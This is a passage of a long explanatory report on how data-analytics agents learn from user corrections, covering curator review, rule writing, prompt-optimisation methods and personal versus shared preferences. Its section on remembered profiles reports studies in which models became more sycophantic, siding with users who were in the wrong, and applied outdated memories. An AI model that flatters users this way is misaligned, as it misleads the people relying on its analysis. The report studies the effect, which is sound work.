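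In *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, Xu mentions notes for a team's channel, a level between personal and global notes. The agent retrieves relevant notes when a question arrives, and her team plans to have a separate process later merge duplicates and remove unhelpful notes. Until then, a mistaken note can influence answers. Asked about this, Xu replied, "There are bad memories too, absolutely," but added that the model often ignores a note that doesn't fit and that engineers can inspect its reasoning when an answer fails. Her team plans to use thumbs ratings and replies in Slack for a different purpose, to train a specialised model.

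*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027) describes an agent that stores business knowledge as separate entries for things such as customers, metric formulas and the matching database columns. It accepts only confirmed feedback that identifies the faulty entry, the change needed and the evidence for it. The software makes the change in a trial copy, then tests the copy with questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should stay the same. It adopts the new version only if both groups of answers are as expected.

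Pan and colleagues tested this with 22 pieces of confirmed feedback on public air-quality data. AgentOnto made every correction, answered all 29 related questions correctly and kept all the answers that should have stayed the same. An agent that stored its reflections on the feedback as text notes made 89.7% of the corrections and preserved 86.2% of the earlier correct answers. An agent that learned nothing preserved only 75.9%, because the model didn't always give the same answer twice. The test therefore supports targeted updates but doesn't show that notes damage other answers. Because the feedback was already confirmed, the test also doesn't cover rejecting mistaken complaints.

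AgentOnto has also run at a consumer-goods manufacturer, where 15 customer accounts completed 144 sessions in a week of observation. Pan and colleagues report that all 106 totals and similar calculations returned a result, up from 84% of such operations in earlier testing, but this count includes any result, even a wrong one. A separate set of 24 tasks provides better evidence. The agent passed 20 of them, then all 24 after an update added a missing rule for calculating total share across price segments. This shows that one precise correction can fix several related failures, but not how often users would supply one.

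### The case for and against curator approval

A curator can stop a bad change, such as one prompted by a mistaken complaint about the 38 million, before it reaches everyone. She can also notice that two departments define "active customer" differently, which neither department could tell from its own complaint. An agent that saves every correction straight to shared memory lacks this protection. Xu's bad memories and the possible harm from LinkedIn's notes suggest the danger is real, though neither case measures how many errors a curator would have caught.

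The main problem is delay. Suppose 20 people a day ask for last quarter's revenue and the complaint waits five working days for review. The tool will give 100 more wrong answers after somebody has already identified the problem. *GenEdit*, which describes a query-writing system that turns criticism into proposed edits, reports that in early deployments experts passed feedback to engineers, who updated the system by hand, and that this was unsustainable. The system now drafts and tests the changes itself, but a person must still approve them before they go live.

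When a tool drafts changes automatically, the backlog can move to the people who review them. Snowflake (2026) reports that its first design analysed up to 50 verified queries and presented every improvement to the semantic layer as one large change. Early users were reluctant to accept it, even when test scores had clearly risen, because they didn't fully understand what it would do to a live system. Snowflake then split the change into separate suggestions, but this could leave a user with 50 decisions and no obvious way to tell which mattered. To check a definition of "active users", for example, an analyst had to leave the editor and consult a dashboard or run a query. If each check took 15 minutes, 50 suggestions would take more than 12 hours, and the analyst would be tempted to approve the last 30 without checking.

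Snowflake plans to build an agent that searches documents, Slack conversations and dashboards, then gives the analyst a suggestion with the evidence attached. This would help with the right part of the job, which is checking whether a suggestion is correct. An analyst can read a proposed line about fiscal quarters in seconds, but needs much longer to find out whether finance really uses them.

Approval is also only as reliable as the curator's knowledge. Products grant editing rights to people who manage data models, and those people may understand the tables well but not know which calendar the board uses. Such a curator can reject the finance manager's correction or approve the sales team's mistake, and either decision carries more authority than an ordinary user's opinion.

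The delay is usually worth it for shared definitions, as long as the person who approves a change is responsible for the definition or asks someone who is. A company could send feedback about fiscal periods to finance and feedback about faulty table joins to the data team. It could also review complaints in order of how many people ask the affected question, and Snowflake's frequency counts would help with this.

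## How does a correction become a better prompt?

Whoever reviews a complaint still has to turn it into a change that also improves the agent's answers to other questions. The correction "We use fiscal quarters, so last quarter was August to October" is enough to fix one answer on 6 December, but it doesn't establish what "last quarter" should mean in March or whether every department follows the same calendar.

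### From complaint to rule

A curator can work through six steps by hand, and software can do parts of most of them.

**1. The curator groups similar failures.** Complaints about revenue, costs and refunds may all come from the same misreading of "quarter". Error messages don't help much in sorting them because many wrong queries run normally. In *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied failed queries on Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions with databases and known correct queries. The query ran but returned the wrong result in 85% of the Spider failures and 58% of the BIRD failures. Labels assigned automatically from the error messages were right only about 48% of the time. A curator would do better to group complaints by the part of the query that is wrong, which is the date filter in the "quarter" example.

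**2. Find the cause in the traces.** In *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge*, Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues (2026) change the wrong query one clause at a time until the result is correct. For the query that returned 33 million, changing the revenue column or the joined tables wouldn't help, but changing the dates to August–October gives 38 million, so the fault is in the date filter. This takes longer than asking a language model to compare the wrong query with the right one, but they found that such comparisons often gave incorrect or trivial explanations.

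One correction can also contain several repairs. *MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corrected query that counted each customer once, required every customer to have an order and left out inactive customers. A later query had only the double-counting fault, so applying all three repairs would have removed customers who belonged in the answer. The paper's software undoes one repair at a time while keeping the others, checks whether the question required it, and stores each necessary repair separately. If the finance manager's corrected query also excludes test orders, the curator should treat that as a second rule and confirm it separately.

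**3. Choose the smallest change.** The best change fixes the shared cause and alters as few other answers as possible. A definition works well for a term that has one meaning across the company. An instruction is better when the meaning depends on the question. An example query can show a calculation that is hard to describe, such as finding the last complete fiscal quarter from today's date. If a fact matters to only a few questions, the curator can store it as a retrieval note, which the software adds to the context only when a question seems to need it.

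**4. Write it.** *SDAM* (2026), which describes a memory system for query-writing agents, gives each stored rule four parts: the pattern it concerns, the condition that triggers it, the correction, and an "anchor" naming the tables and columns involved. The trigger is easy to forget because the person complaining has only one case in mind. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) addresses the same problem by telling its prompt-writing model not to make instructions too specific to a single question.

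**5. The curator tests it.** She reruns the question that caused the complaint and, as AgentOnto does, checks related answers that should change and others that shouldn't. She also has to use a fixed date in the test, because the correct months depend on it.

**6. Record where the rule came from.** A short note should list who reported the problem, who confirmed the rule, the trace and the date. Without this note, a curator who finds the rule a year later can't tell whether it is still needed or whom to ask.

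### Three versions of the fiscal rule

Suppose the curator considers these three rules:

- **Too narrow:** "Last quarter means August to October."
- **Too broad:** "Always use fiscal periods."
- **Sound:** "The fiscal year starts on 1 February, so its quarters are February–April, May–July, August–October and November–January. In questions about revenue, costs and budgets, 'quarter' means a fiscal quarter, and 'last quarter' means the latest one that was complete when the user asked. Use calendar quarters for payroll tax and whenever the user asks for them."

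| Rule | "Revenue last quarter", 6 December | "Revenue last quarter", 10 March | "Payroll tax last quarter", 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | August–October, correct | August–October, **wrong** | August–October, **wrong** |
| Too broad | August–October, correct if the agent can find the fiscal calendar elsewhere | November–January, correct on the same condition | August–October, **wrong** |
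| Sound | August–October, correct | November–January, correct | July–September, correct |

The answer to the payroll question is wrong because US employers report payroll tax by calendar quarter, whatever their fiscal year. All three rules can produce the right answer to the original question, so a curator who tests only that question can't tell them apart. She also couldn't have worked out the payroll exception from the finance manager's complaint, so she would have to ask finance where the fiscal calendar doesn't apply.

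### Retrieving stored corrections

The simplest automatic method is to store past corrections and retrieve the relevant ones for each new question. Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this at JPMorganChase in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*. A language model simulated the human expert, with access to the correct query and notes on the database. It gave the agent feedback on what was wrong with each attempt until the query was right or the conversation reached a limit, usually 25 steps.

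After each success, the agent listed its mistakes, picked out the expert's information that had fixed them, and reworded that information so it would apply to other questions. Its memory held up to four kinds of entries: questions paired with correct queries, the reworded lessons, SQL fragments for smaller tasks, and facts about the database.

The researchers used BIRD questions about 11 databases. For each database, the agent practised on half of the questions with the expert's help, then answered questions alone. Its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 81.7% on the questions it had practised and from 32.4% to 51.3% on the other half. The second gain is the better estimate of how far the lessons carried over to new questions.

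Most of that improvement came from saved queries. When the agent stored only questions and correct queries, it reached 49.4% on new questions, so the lessons, fragments and facts together added 1.9 points. In a simpler agent that couldn't reason step by step about what it had retrieved, adding the lessons reduced accuracy from 47.0% to 43.7%. The lessons helped with joins and totals, but agents without them were better at fixing filters. The fiscal-quarter mistake is a filter error, which is a reason to save a corrected query along with the written rule.

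A saved query can also mislead the agent. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent retrieved a similar past question and copied its product category filter into a query that didn't need one. Their system therefore has the agent draft a query first, then looks for rules that match the draft's columns and clauses. This could find the fiscal rule for a question such as "Are we ahead of budget?", which doesn't mention quarters but may lead to a query that uses them. Accuracy improved by up to 16.9% on Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, and by up to 13.7% on BIRD. Systems that retrieved ordinary memories gained less than 5%.

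Liu and colleagues also check each retrieved repair against the database before using it. If the stored repair removes duplicate customers, for instance, their software checks the current result for duplicates. Across 1,785 queries, it fixed 261 that were wrong and broke 18 that had been right.

Corrections from a company's own database probably help much more than generic ones. Vo and colleagues gave an agent up to seven attempts to repair each failed query and told it after each attempt whether the result was right. Adding a memory of earlier repairs raised accuracy from 66.3% to 69.8% on Spider, but only from 47.4% to 48.4% on BIRD. When the agent could use only repairs from other databases, its accuracy on BIRD fell to 45.7%, lower than with no memory.

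### GEPA's search for better prompts

Software can rewrite the prompt itself instead of storing corrections separately, and keep the versions that work. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the traces of several runs, explains in words what went wrong, and proposes new instructions. A trace contains much more information than a score. For example, it can include the query that used the wrong months and produced the 33 million.

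In outline, the method works like this:

```
split the questions into a training set and a validation set
pool = [starting prompt]
score the starting prompt on every validation question

while runs remain in the budget:
    parent = choose_parent(pool)
    batch = a few training questions
    run the agent with parent on batch
    collect the traces, scores and written feedback
    child = a language model's rewrite of parent, given that material
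    run the agent with child on the same batch
    if child scores higher than parent on batch:
        score child on every validation question
        add child to pool

return the prompt with the best average validation score

choose_parent(pool):
    keep prompts with the top score (ties count) on at least one
        validation question
    drop any prompt that another one equals or beats on every question
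        and beats on at least one
    choose one at random, weighted by its number of top scores
```

The choice of parent matters because the best prompt overall may lack a useful rule that a weaker prompt has. Suppose an agent using prompt A answers eight of ten validation questions correctly but misses the two about fiscal quarters. With prompt B, it answers only five correctly, including those two. A search that always revises the leading prompt would abandon B. GEPA keeps both, choosing A as the parent with probability 8/13 and B with probability 5/13, so later versions can build on B's fiscal rule. In tests on four tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always chose the leading prompt.

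In the version of their paper presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6 percentage points higher on average and up to 19 points higher, with up to 35 times fewer runs. GRPO scored higher on one set of competition maths problems, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

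The tasks included maths, following instructions and answering questions from several documents, but not database queries. The scores came from known answers or automatic measures. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can also use written explanations from human graders, so it could use users' comments too. But comments can't replace the scores, because GEPA has to score new answers every time it changes the prompt, and the user has reacted only to the old answer. An operator would need to turn complaints into test questions with confirmed answers, such as 38 million for August to October.

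A tutorial from OpenAI, *Self-Evolving Agents* by Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues (2025), shows how a company might connect ratings to this kind of rewriting. Its example task is summarising documents for drug regulators. Reviewers mark outputs as good or bad and add comments, and the software generates a new prompt from them. In the automated version, the software keeps revising the prompt until the combined score passes a threshold, such as 0.8, or it runs out of retries and alerts an engineer. For the manual version, the tutorial suggests stopping when, among other possible signs, more than 80% of outputs get positive feedback. Stopping there would be risky in analytics, because an agent could pass 80% and still get every question about quarters wrong.

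### Rewriting the prompt after each failure

In *Self-Refining Prompt Induction for Streaming Text-to-SQL*, Rossiello, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrite one prompt instead of keeping a pool. Their assistant writes queries for Confluent's streaming database, which processes events such as payments as they arrive. The database has its own rules for handling time, which general-purpose models often get wrong.

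The model writes a query to answer a training question. Three other language models compare this query with a reference query known to run on the database, and each returns yes, maybe or no with an explanation. Unless all three return yes, a "refiner" reads the explanations and rewrites the whole prompt. It is instructed to write general rules and to treat the explanations as fallible. If the new prompt fixes the failed question, the software retests questions fixed earlier in the round and 12 others that had passed. It accepts the rewrite if no more than one of the retested questions now fails.

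The prompt grew from 337 characters to 29,701 after the first round and 75,234 after the seventh. The researchers preferred the sixth-round version because the seventh round lowered the score on the training questions. For the main test, they used a version compressed to 59,787 characters on 257 questions from business areas left out of the training. The average judge score of GPT-6.1 Sol, the model used to develop the prompt, rose from 85.3% to 97.5%. The six other models tested also improved with the same prompt, and gains across all seven ranged from 7.1 to 19.2 points.

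The researchers also tried building prompts from other sources of rules:

| Source of the rules | Prompt length (characters) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt only | 337 | 84.2% |
| 54 pages of documentation | about 19,900 | 85.2% |
| The database's formal grammar | about 18,500 | 84.9% |
| Error messages from failed queries | about 19,200 | 85.8% |
| Reference queries and judges' comments | about 68,500 | 98.1% |

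The comparison between sources is uneven because the last prompt was much longer and went through more rounds of improvement. The judges who scored it had also guided its development, so some of the gain may come from fitting their preferences. Still, there is good reason to expect reference queries to be more useful. The prompt based on error messages did raise the share of accepted queries from 78.3% to 85.2%, but error messages reveal only the queries that the database rejects. The query for 33 million ran without an error, and no database manual contains the company's fiscal calendar. The reference query provides that information here, but in analytics it would have to come from a correction by someone who knows the calendar.

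References can contain hidden assumptions too. In one training question about mobile phones switching between cells, the reference query used the value "success", while the model's query used "succeeded". The table description mentioned success but didn't list the stored values. All three judges rejected the model's query, and the refiner eventually wrote a general rule to treat words in such descriptions as stored values. That rule could easily be wrong for another table. A curator could have found the right value by looking at the column.

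### What the tests used as feedback

None of the gains above come from real users' feedback.

| Study | Questions | What determined whether an answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | BIRD | Known correct queries, with advice from a simulated expert |
| Vo and colleagues | Spider and BIRD | Known correct results |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Spider 2.0 and BIRD | Known correct queries |
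| Liu and colleagues | BIRD and ScienceBenchmark | Known correct queries |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Six tasks without databases | Known answers and automatic scores |
| Rossiello and colleagues | Synthetic questions based on 30 expert examples | Language models that saw a reference query |

The results therefore show how well these methods work with reliable corrections. The methods would probably do worse with ordinary complaints, which are often vague and sometimes mistaken. Rossiello and colleagues' assistant is now in early access, but so far they have reported only informal positive feedback from experts.

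### How added rules make an agent worse

A new rule can contradict an existing one. If the curator adds "quarters follow the calendar" at the sales team's request in June and "quarters are fiscal" at finance's request in December, the model may follow either rule. The answer could then change with the wording of the question, or even between two runs of the same question. Before adding a rule, the curator should search the existing definitions, instructions and examples for the same term. She may be able to give each rule its own conditions, such as calendar quarters for sales commissions and fiscal quarters for company revenue. If both departments mean the same figure, someone with authority over both has to choose. Until then, the agent should ask users which calendar they want.

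Adding a sentence to the prompt for every complaint makes it longer, but not necessarily better. *Effectiveness of Prompt Optimization in NL2SQL Systems* (Gurajada, Kandogan and Rahman, 2025) compared several ways of choosing instructions and examples for BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. A prompt of 6,495 tokens reached 59.2% accuracy, while one of 84,519 tokens reached 55.0%. The shorter prompt also had better-chosen examples, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

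Irrelevant text in a prompt can make a model much less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to search for harmful additions to a prompt for competition maths. Inserting trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins next to the formatting instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer. No curator would add such text on purpose, but the result is a reason not to assume that an unnecessary note is harmless.

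Long prompts also increase costs. The compressed prompt from Rossiello and colleagues adds about 7,400 words to every request, and it more than doubled the length of two models' outputs. Much of the text may be unnecessary. In a separate test, they shortened a 68,497-character prompt to 32,400 characters, and its score fell by only 0.19 points. They scored each version only once, so small differences could be chance. An average score can also hide the loss of a rare rule. If a language model shortens the fiscal rule and drops the payroll exception, the payroll answers will be wrong, but there are too few of them to change the average much.

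A prompt can overfit to the users who complain most. A manager who complains ten times about decimals creates more feedback than a colleague who reports once that an answer used the wrong quarter. The curator should judge a problem by how many people it affects and how serious it is, not by the number of complaints.

Even a justified fix can break other answers. In the last five rounds of the streaming study, 88 rewrites fixed their target question, but the software rejected 52 of them because too many other questions then failed. Some of those failures were probably random. The check also missed some problems, since four of the 29 query types in the final test did worse on average with the new prompt, and queries that remove duplicate records lost about 8 points.

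**Stale rules.** Rules can become wrong when the data team changes the database. If the team renames a column, a saved query that uses the old name will fail with an error, which somebody will probably notice. But if a rule excludes orders with the status "test" and the team changes that status to "internal", the query will still run and will add test orders to revenue without an error. Cook and colleagues list outdated knowledge of the database as a limitation of their method.

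The anchors in *SDAM* let a curator find rules at risk by looking up every rule tied to the changed column. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper about AI memory in general, recommends treating a change in data structure as a versioned "migration" that updates the prompts and checks at the same time. Neither method will catch changes outside the database. If the company moves the start of its fiscal year to January, every column will stay the same but the fiscal rule will be wrong, so the rule also needs an owner in finance who will report the change.

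### When a prompt change is not enough

No instruction can produce the right revenue if October's orders haven't reached the database or a faulty import has stored some of them twice. The data team has to fix the data. A curator who writes a workaround into the prompt has to remove it after the repair, or the agent will adjust for an error that no longer exists.

The model may also be too weak to use the rules. In the streaming study, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.5% with the compressed prompt, while GPT-OSS 120B improved only from 46.4% to 53.5% with the same prompt. If a clear, relevant rule keeps failing, trying a stronger model makes more sense than adding another version of the rule.

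Even a capable model can fail to follow an instruction, as Thumbtack's agent did when it skipped the table it was told to use. When a figure has to be right every time, the company should put the calculation in a verified query or in the database itself. For example, the data team could add a column that labels each order with its fiscal quarter. The agent would still have to choose that column, but it would no longer have to work out each quarter's dates.

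## When should a preference apply to one user rather than everyone?

Some reasonable requests don't belong in the shared context. Suppose the curator receives three more requests. Finance wants fiscal quarters for all revenue questions. The tax team wants calendar quarters because it compares revenue with tax returns that follow the calendar. One sales manager wants bar charts instead of tables. If the curator applied all three to everyone, the first two would conflict and the third would bother people who prefer tables.

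### A rule for scope

A preference that changes only how a figure looks can apply to one user, but a preference that changes the figure itself needs the agreement of the people who will rely on it. One way to decide is to imagine two colleagues comparing their answers to the same question. It does no harm if one has a bar chart and the other a table of the same figures, but if one has 33 million and the other 38 million, at least one of them may draw the wrong conclusion.

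| Kind of preference | Example | Applies to | Who may set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact or metric definition | What counts as revenue; when each fiscal quarter starts | The organisation | The department responsible for the definition, through a curator |
| Working convention | "Quarter" means a calendar quarter in the tax team's work | A team | The team's lead, or someone the lead names |
| Presentation | Bar charts, fewer decimals | One user | That user |

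Teams and individuals may choose among the organisation's definitions but shouldn't change them. The tax team can choose the calendar quarter, but it can't decide that revenue excludes refunds. A manager responsible for Europe can make European sales her default, as long as "Europe" and "sales" keep their shared meanings. These defaults still change the total, so the agent should print them beside the answer, for example "33 million, July to September, calendar quarter". Otherwise a tax analyst could forward the 33 million to finance and restart the original argument. A period named in the question should override any default.

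A single message can contain preferences with different scopes, such as "We use fiscal quarters, and I'd rather see a bar chart." *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split such messages into separate points, then check whether an answer that ignored each point could still fully meet the original request. If it couldn't, the point becomes part of the agent's default behaviour. Otherwise, the point becomes an optional refinement that applies only in suitable circumstances. In the example, using fiscal quarters would become default behaviour and the bar chart would be an optional refinement. Vague or unrelated remarks change nothing. The test doesn't show whether an optional refinement should apply to one person or a team, so that needs a separate decision.

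A simpler filter is to remember only style changes. When learning from a user's email edits, *DoubleAgents* (2025) prompts the model to describe changes to format and style and ignore changes to content, such as specific dates. An analytics agent could remember that a user turned a table into a chart, but send a change of dates to the curator.

### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Much of the later work on learning written preferences from edits builds on PRELUDE, a framework that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, and CIPHER, their method for it. For each new writing task, CIPHER works like this:

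1. The software finds the most similar past tasks, either one or five of them, by comparing numerical representations of their text.
2. A language model combines the preferences stored with those tasks into one description, and the agent uses it to write a draft.
3. The user edits the draft. The cost of the round is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version.
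4. If the cost is above a set threshold, a language model writes a new preference that would explain the edit. If not, the software keeps the description it has just used, because a model asked to explain a nearly untouched draft would wrongly conclude that the user has no preferences.
5. The software stores the preference with the task.

The aim is to minimise the total cost, c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T, over T tasks. Gao and colleagues tested the method on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 simulated a user with a different hidden preference for each type of source document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. The agent received each document without a label for its type.

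| Method | Total edits to summaries (tokens) | Total edits to emails (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, continually updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Correct preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by nearly a third for summaries and almost three-quarters for emails. Seven human evaluators compared its summaries with those of the best alternative, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 cases. Scope matters even for one user. As the second row shows, applying a single preference to every document led to 20% more editing of summaries than no learning at all. Gao and colleagues suggest that the single preference made the agent commit more strongly to one style, which was often the wrong one.

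In analytics, the size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. Changing two dates in a query takes a few keystrokes and can move the answer by 5 million, while reformatting a table can alter every line without changing a number.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) criticises the test for other reasons. Several hidden preferences overlapped ("short", "brief" and "concise" appeared in four of the five summary styles), and some described what a model would do anyway. The simulated user also made no edits to any acceptable draft, so the test couldn't distinguish a good draft from an excellent one. The accuracy of the inferred preference was only weakly correlated with the amount of editing (−0.43).

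PROSE learns a user's preferences from texts they have written. It infers a preference, uses it to write a draft, compares the draft with the user's text and revises the preference, repeating this several times. It then splits the inferred preference into parts and drops any that the user's earlier texts don't support. On a redesigned test with a simulated user, PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER. Checking against earlier examples would be useful in analytics too, since a manager who asks for a bar chart once may want it only for that comparison.

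### Changed, conflicting and irrelevant preferences

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on preferences that changed over time, unlike the hidden preferences in PRELUDE. It used four simulated users over 99 sessions representing four months. The preferences concerned how the users wanted to be helped, such as how much detail to give or whether to ask before acting. Some differed between work and personal life, and five per user changed during that time.

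Agents without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely better than the 45.2% expected from guessing. Agents that read a complete file of notes reached 59.2%. Three systems that retrieved stored messages or notes for each request did no better than agents without memory. When the researchers put the correct preference in the prompt, the agents chose it almost every time, so the main difficulty was getting the preference into the prompt. The retrieval systems had supplied a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 sampled prompts. They mostly retrieved what the user had worked on and left out how the user had wanted it done.

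The file helped somewhat when preferences changed. Agents that used it chose correctly both before and after a change 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% without memory. But when preferences differed between work and personal life, they got both settings right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. One user had asked in a personal conversation to handle one task at a time, and most of the agents then applied that preference at work too. An analytics agent could make the same mistake if it stored a tax analyst's use of calendar quarters as a fact about her, because it would also use them when she helped finance with a board report. It would be safer to attach the convention to the tax team's workspace.

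Old preferences can also survive alongside new ones. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on cases where a user had replaced an earlier preference. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, but 41% of the time when it relied on the memory system Mem0. The smaller model Qwen3-8B answered only 24% of cases correctly with another memory system, even though it received both the old and new preferences in nearly every case. For a setting that has one current value, such as a default chart type, the software can avoid this problem by overwriting the old value.

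An agent may also apply a memory that has nothing to do with the question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median failure rate of 53% across 18 models on such cases. This overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for cases that caused failures and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. Their tests of memory filters are more informative. When they let through only memories that closely resembled the question, the average rate of failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate of failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A language model worked better as the filter, reducing the first rate from 50% to 31% and raising the second from 19% to 27%.

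Some conflicts can't be resolved correctly until the user supplies more information. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 541 such conflicts for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*. In one, the best way to reach a colleague depends on which job he is doing that day, and the user doesn't say. All five models tested were better at describing the conflicts than at asking the question that would resolve them. An analytics agent that can't tell which calendar applies could at least give the total under each calendar, with the dates it covers.

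*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) criticises most tests of memory in personalisation for checking only whether an agent can recall synthetic facts. The tests above are more demanding, but they still use invented users, and none involves an analytics tool.

### Does a remembered profile make an agent more agreeable?

An agent that knows a user well might also become more reluctant to contradict her. Jain, Park and colleagues studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using real conversations from 38 US students who each made an average of 90 queries to a chatbot over two weeks. A language model summarized each student's conversations into a memory profile. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the profiles. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the person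 asking to be in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was at all at fault.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without a profile | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

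For the first three models, supplying the full conversations instead of a profile had much smaller effects, from 2 to 12 points. The profile prompt also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. It counted agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the increase came from the profile matching the user, not from the extra text. The average increase fell to 2.4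 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message.

The estimates differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. Jain and colleagues tested models on personal disputes, where tact and flattery are hard to separate, and explicitly told them to personalise. The average of 7 points is probably closer to the effect of a profile alone, though it comes from synthetic users. Both studies are good evidence that profiles can increase sycophancy, but the effect depends heavily on the model, so a company would have to test the one it uses.

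In analytics, the risk is greatest when the agent interprets a figure. If a manager's profile contains the note "believes the spring campaign raised revenue" and she asks why revenue rose, the agent might credit the campaign without checking other causes. Memory can also affect plain factual answers. Xiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash factual questions along with misleading memories of the user's beliefs or preferences. Its accuracy fell from 74% without memory to between 56% and 63%, depending on the memory system.

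Telling the model to be careful with memories is only a partial solution. Xiang and colleagues found that such an instruction often helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but made answers worse by 13 to 21 points when the agent should have used the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made answers worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. An analytics agent could go further by running the query and writing its findings without the personal profile, then applying the user's chart and formatting settings. It could also store only the user's settings, not their beliefs. However, the agent then couldn't adjust its analysis to what the user already knows.

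A user may also refer to a memory that doesn't exist, for example by saying "As I told you, we exclude refunds." *OP-Bench* (2026) treats agreeing with such a claim as a form of sycophancy. The agent should check its records before accepting the claim. Whether or not it finds a record, the scope rule would stop it from changing the definition of revenue.

### Whose preferences win when feedback is pooled?

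Suppose two analysts each ask 40 questions a week, and eight managers each ask five. The analysts want 100 rows of data under every answer, and the managers want 10. If everyone reacts to every answer, the analysts supply 80 of the 120 reactions. Following the majority of reactions would then give everyone 100 rows, although eight of the ten users want 10. Counting each person once would give everyone 10 rows, which is too few for the analysts.

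An average number of rows would suit nobody. The average is (80 × 100 + 40 × 10) / 120 = 70 rows when weighted by reactions and (2 × 100 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 28 rows when weighted by person. A personal setting gives each user the right number. Pooled feedback is still useful for choosing what new users see first, provided that the company counts each person once and looks at analysts and managers separately.

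Definitions shouldn't be decided by vote. When teams follow different conventions, pooling their feedback can harm the smaller team. If finance asks about "last quarter" three times as often as the tax team, a vote will choose fiscal quarters and the tax team will always get the wrong dates.

Voting between memories works badly even when they all belong to one user. Yang and colleagues tried it on preferences that depended on context, and the vote was tied in 28% of cases. The margin was at most one memory in 71.5% of cases, including the ties, so one more memory could often have changed the outcome.

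The same issue arises when developers train a model on edits. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note that a model learns general preferences from many people's edits, but learns the preferences of a particular person or group if the edits all come from them. Later users may also differ from the people who supplied the edits. Their system therefore trains several versions in different ways and, once people are using it, shifts towards the version whose answers need the least editing.

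### Seeing and correcting what the agent inferred

Users need to be able to read and change the preferences an agent records about them, because inferred preferences are often wrong even when they save the user a lot of editing. In the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing of summaries, the inferred description was closest to the correct hidden preference only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, the figures were 36% and 25%.

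A settings page should list each note in plain language, with its date and the edit or message that prompted it. The manager could then change "prefers bar charts" to "prefers bar charts when comparing regions", delete the note, or turn memory off for one question. If the software infers notes from stored conversations, it must not recreate a deleted note from the same conversation.

The list alone can mislead users, because a stored note may never reach the agent. In two cases that Li, Chen and colleagues examined closely, all three retrieval systems had stored the user's preference but didn't retrieve it when the agent needed it. A user who looked at the list would have assumed the agent was applying the preference. Each answer should therefore name the notes the agent used, as Lightdash's agent does.

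Users should also be able to see the team and company rules behind an answer, even if they can't edit them. A tax analyst who gets an answer of 33 million could then see that it uses the calendar quarter because of a team setting, and whom to ask if she thinks the setting is wrong.

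## How are model weights trained on user reactions?

Training changes the model itself, unlike shared rules and personal notes, which change what the model reads. The standard training methods rely on comparisons between two answers to the same question, but an analytics tool usually shows one answer and gets at most one reaction to it. The finance manager who gives the answer of 33 million a thumbs-down never sees the alternative answer of 38 million. Developers can train directly on such single ratings, train a reward model to predict them, or derive a training signal from whatever the user writes next.

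### From pairs to single ratings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on pairs without a separate reward model. Each example consists of a question x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The method compares the model with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training, and minimises this loss:

```
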